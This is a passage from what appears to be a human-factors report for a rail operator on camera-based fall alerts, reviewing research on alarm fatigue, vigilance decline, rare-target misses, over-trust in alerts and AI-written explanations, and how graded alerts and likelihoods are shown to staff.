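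This evidence is important because it comes from professionals doing their real work, but a comparison of five centres could easily miss a moderate effect. Controllers also watch the aircraft on radar, so an alert usually concerns something they already know about. A station supervisor with 100 cameras has probably not been watching the one that triggers the alarm, so if the supervisor ignores the alarm, the fall may go unseen.

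Other estimates for air traffic alerts are higher than 47%. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisances. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief. The lack of response is weak evidence of alarm fatigue because the danger may have passed or the controller may have already dealt with it.

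The closest match to the rail operator's better model is an air traffic control system in West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* reports that the system produced 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, of which experts judged 313 false. That is about one alert a day, with 1 in 158 real. Controllers could easily handle that volume, so any harm at that site would have to come from them disbelieving the alerts rather than being overloaded by them.

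### People watching without an alarm

Unreliable alarms are worth having if people do even worse without them. People in the security industry often claim that a person's attention to video screens collapses after 20 minutes. Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories made this claim in a 1999 guide to school security technology, writing that most people's attention has by then fallen "well below acceptable levels". She referred to experiments at Sandia about two decades earlier but gave no detection rates from them. The claim may be roughly right for some tasks, but it shouldn't be treated as a measured result.

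Better-documented experiments show that performance declines but does not collapse. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that. Watching a dial is duller than watching a station, but also much simpler.

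People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been searching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, largely because they had learned to give up sooner. Fleck and Mitroff later found that people corrected many of these errors when they could change their last answer, so some of the misses came from pressing "no" too quickly.

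This affects people who check alerts as well as people who watch unaided, because both are searching for something rare. Even with the rail operator's better model, only 1 in 400 of the pictures a checker sees would show a real fall, which is a lower rate than any in Wolfe's experiment. A fallen person in the middle of the picture is easier to find than a tool in clutter, but a distant figure on dark rails may not be.

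One remedy is to show staff more real events. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays. If the rail operator's staff checked 200 alerts a day, adding 22 recorded falls would mean that about 10% of alerts showed what looked like a real event, and would take staff roughly 22 minutes. The operator could also measure how many real alerts staff recognise, which neither the London nor the French trial did. The software would have to identify each test as soon as staff responded, so that nobody stopped a train for a recording or dismissed a real fall as a test.

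### Over-trust and written explanations

People can also believe an alarm too readily. In the gauge experiment, students agreed with 35% of the false alarms, even though they could see the gauge and knew the aid was unreliable. In the group whose aid missed failures, students agreed with the aid that nothing was wrong in only 5% of those cases.

Marking the suspected object may make this worse. In experiments with augmented-reality headsets, cues showing where to look made visual search faster and more accurate, but people also followed the most effective cue blindly when it was wrong. This supports SNCF's preference for showing staff an unmarked picture, though RATP's preference for a marker also makes sense where a few seconds matter and the object is hard to find.

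A vision-language model can also write a reason for its alert. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on text tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their accuracy more than a simple confidence figure did. This result may not apply to video, where a reviewer can quickly check "a person is lying between the rails" against the picture. But the models that Choi and colleagues tested often described a scene correctly and then exaggerated the danger, which could mislead a reviewer who checks only the description. An operator could limit the text to what is visible and where, and let staff judge the danger.

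### Graded alerts and displayed likelihoods

A graded alert has several levels, such as "possible" and "probable", so that staff can answer the stronger ones first. Experimental support for graded alerts is mixed. Schuler describes a study by Sorkin and colleagues in which six students each completed about 8,000 trials. A four-level alarm helped them only when their other task was hard. Wickens and Colcombe found nearly the reverse in their first experiment: a three-level alert sped up responses when steering was easy and slowed them when it was hard. Overall, they found no benefit over a two-level alert.

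The grades in that study carried little information, which may explain the result. In the second experiment, 30 of 42 top-level alerts (71%) were real, compared with 72% for the ordinary alert, so people had little reason to trust the top level more. With a camera, grades could differ far more in how often they are right, provided the model's scores are accurate on that camera's video.

The way a likelihood is expressed also affects how well people understand it. Schuler reports a test in which 48 physicians had to work out how likely a disease was after a positive result. They succeeded in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. A message such as "2 of the last 800 alerts like this were real" is therefore probably easier to use than a percentage.

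However, stating the true probability can discourage people from acting on a small risk. In LeClerc's earlier salting experiments, people who saw a freeze probability of 17% to 23% salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was the better choice. Staff who read "1 in 400" might likewise decide that an alert isn't worth checking. The operator could put the instruction ("check camera 12 now") before the frequency, and use the inserted recordings to find out whether staff still check.
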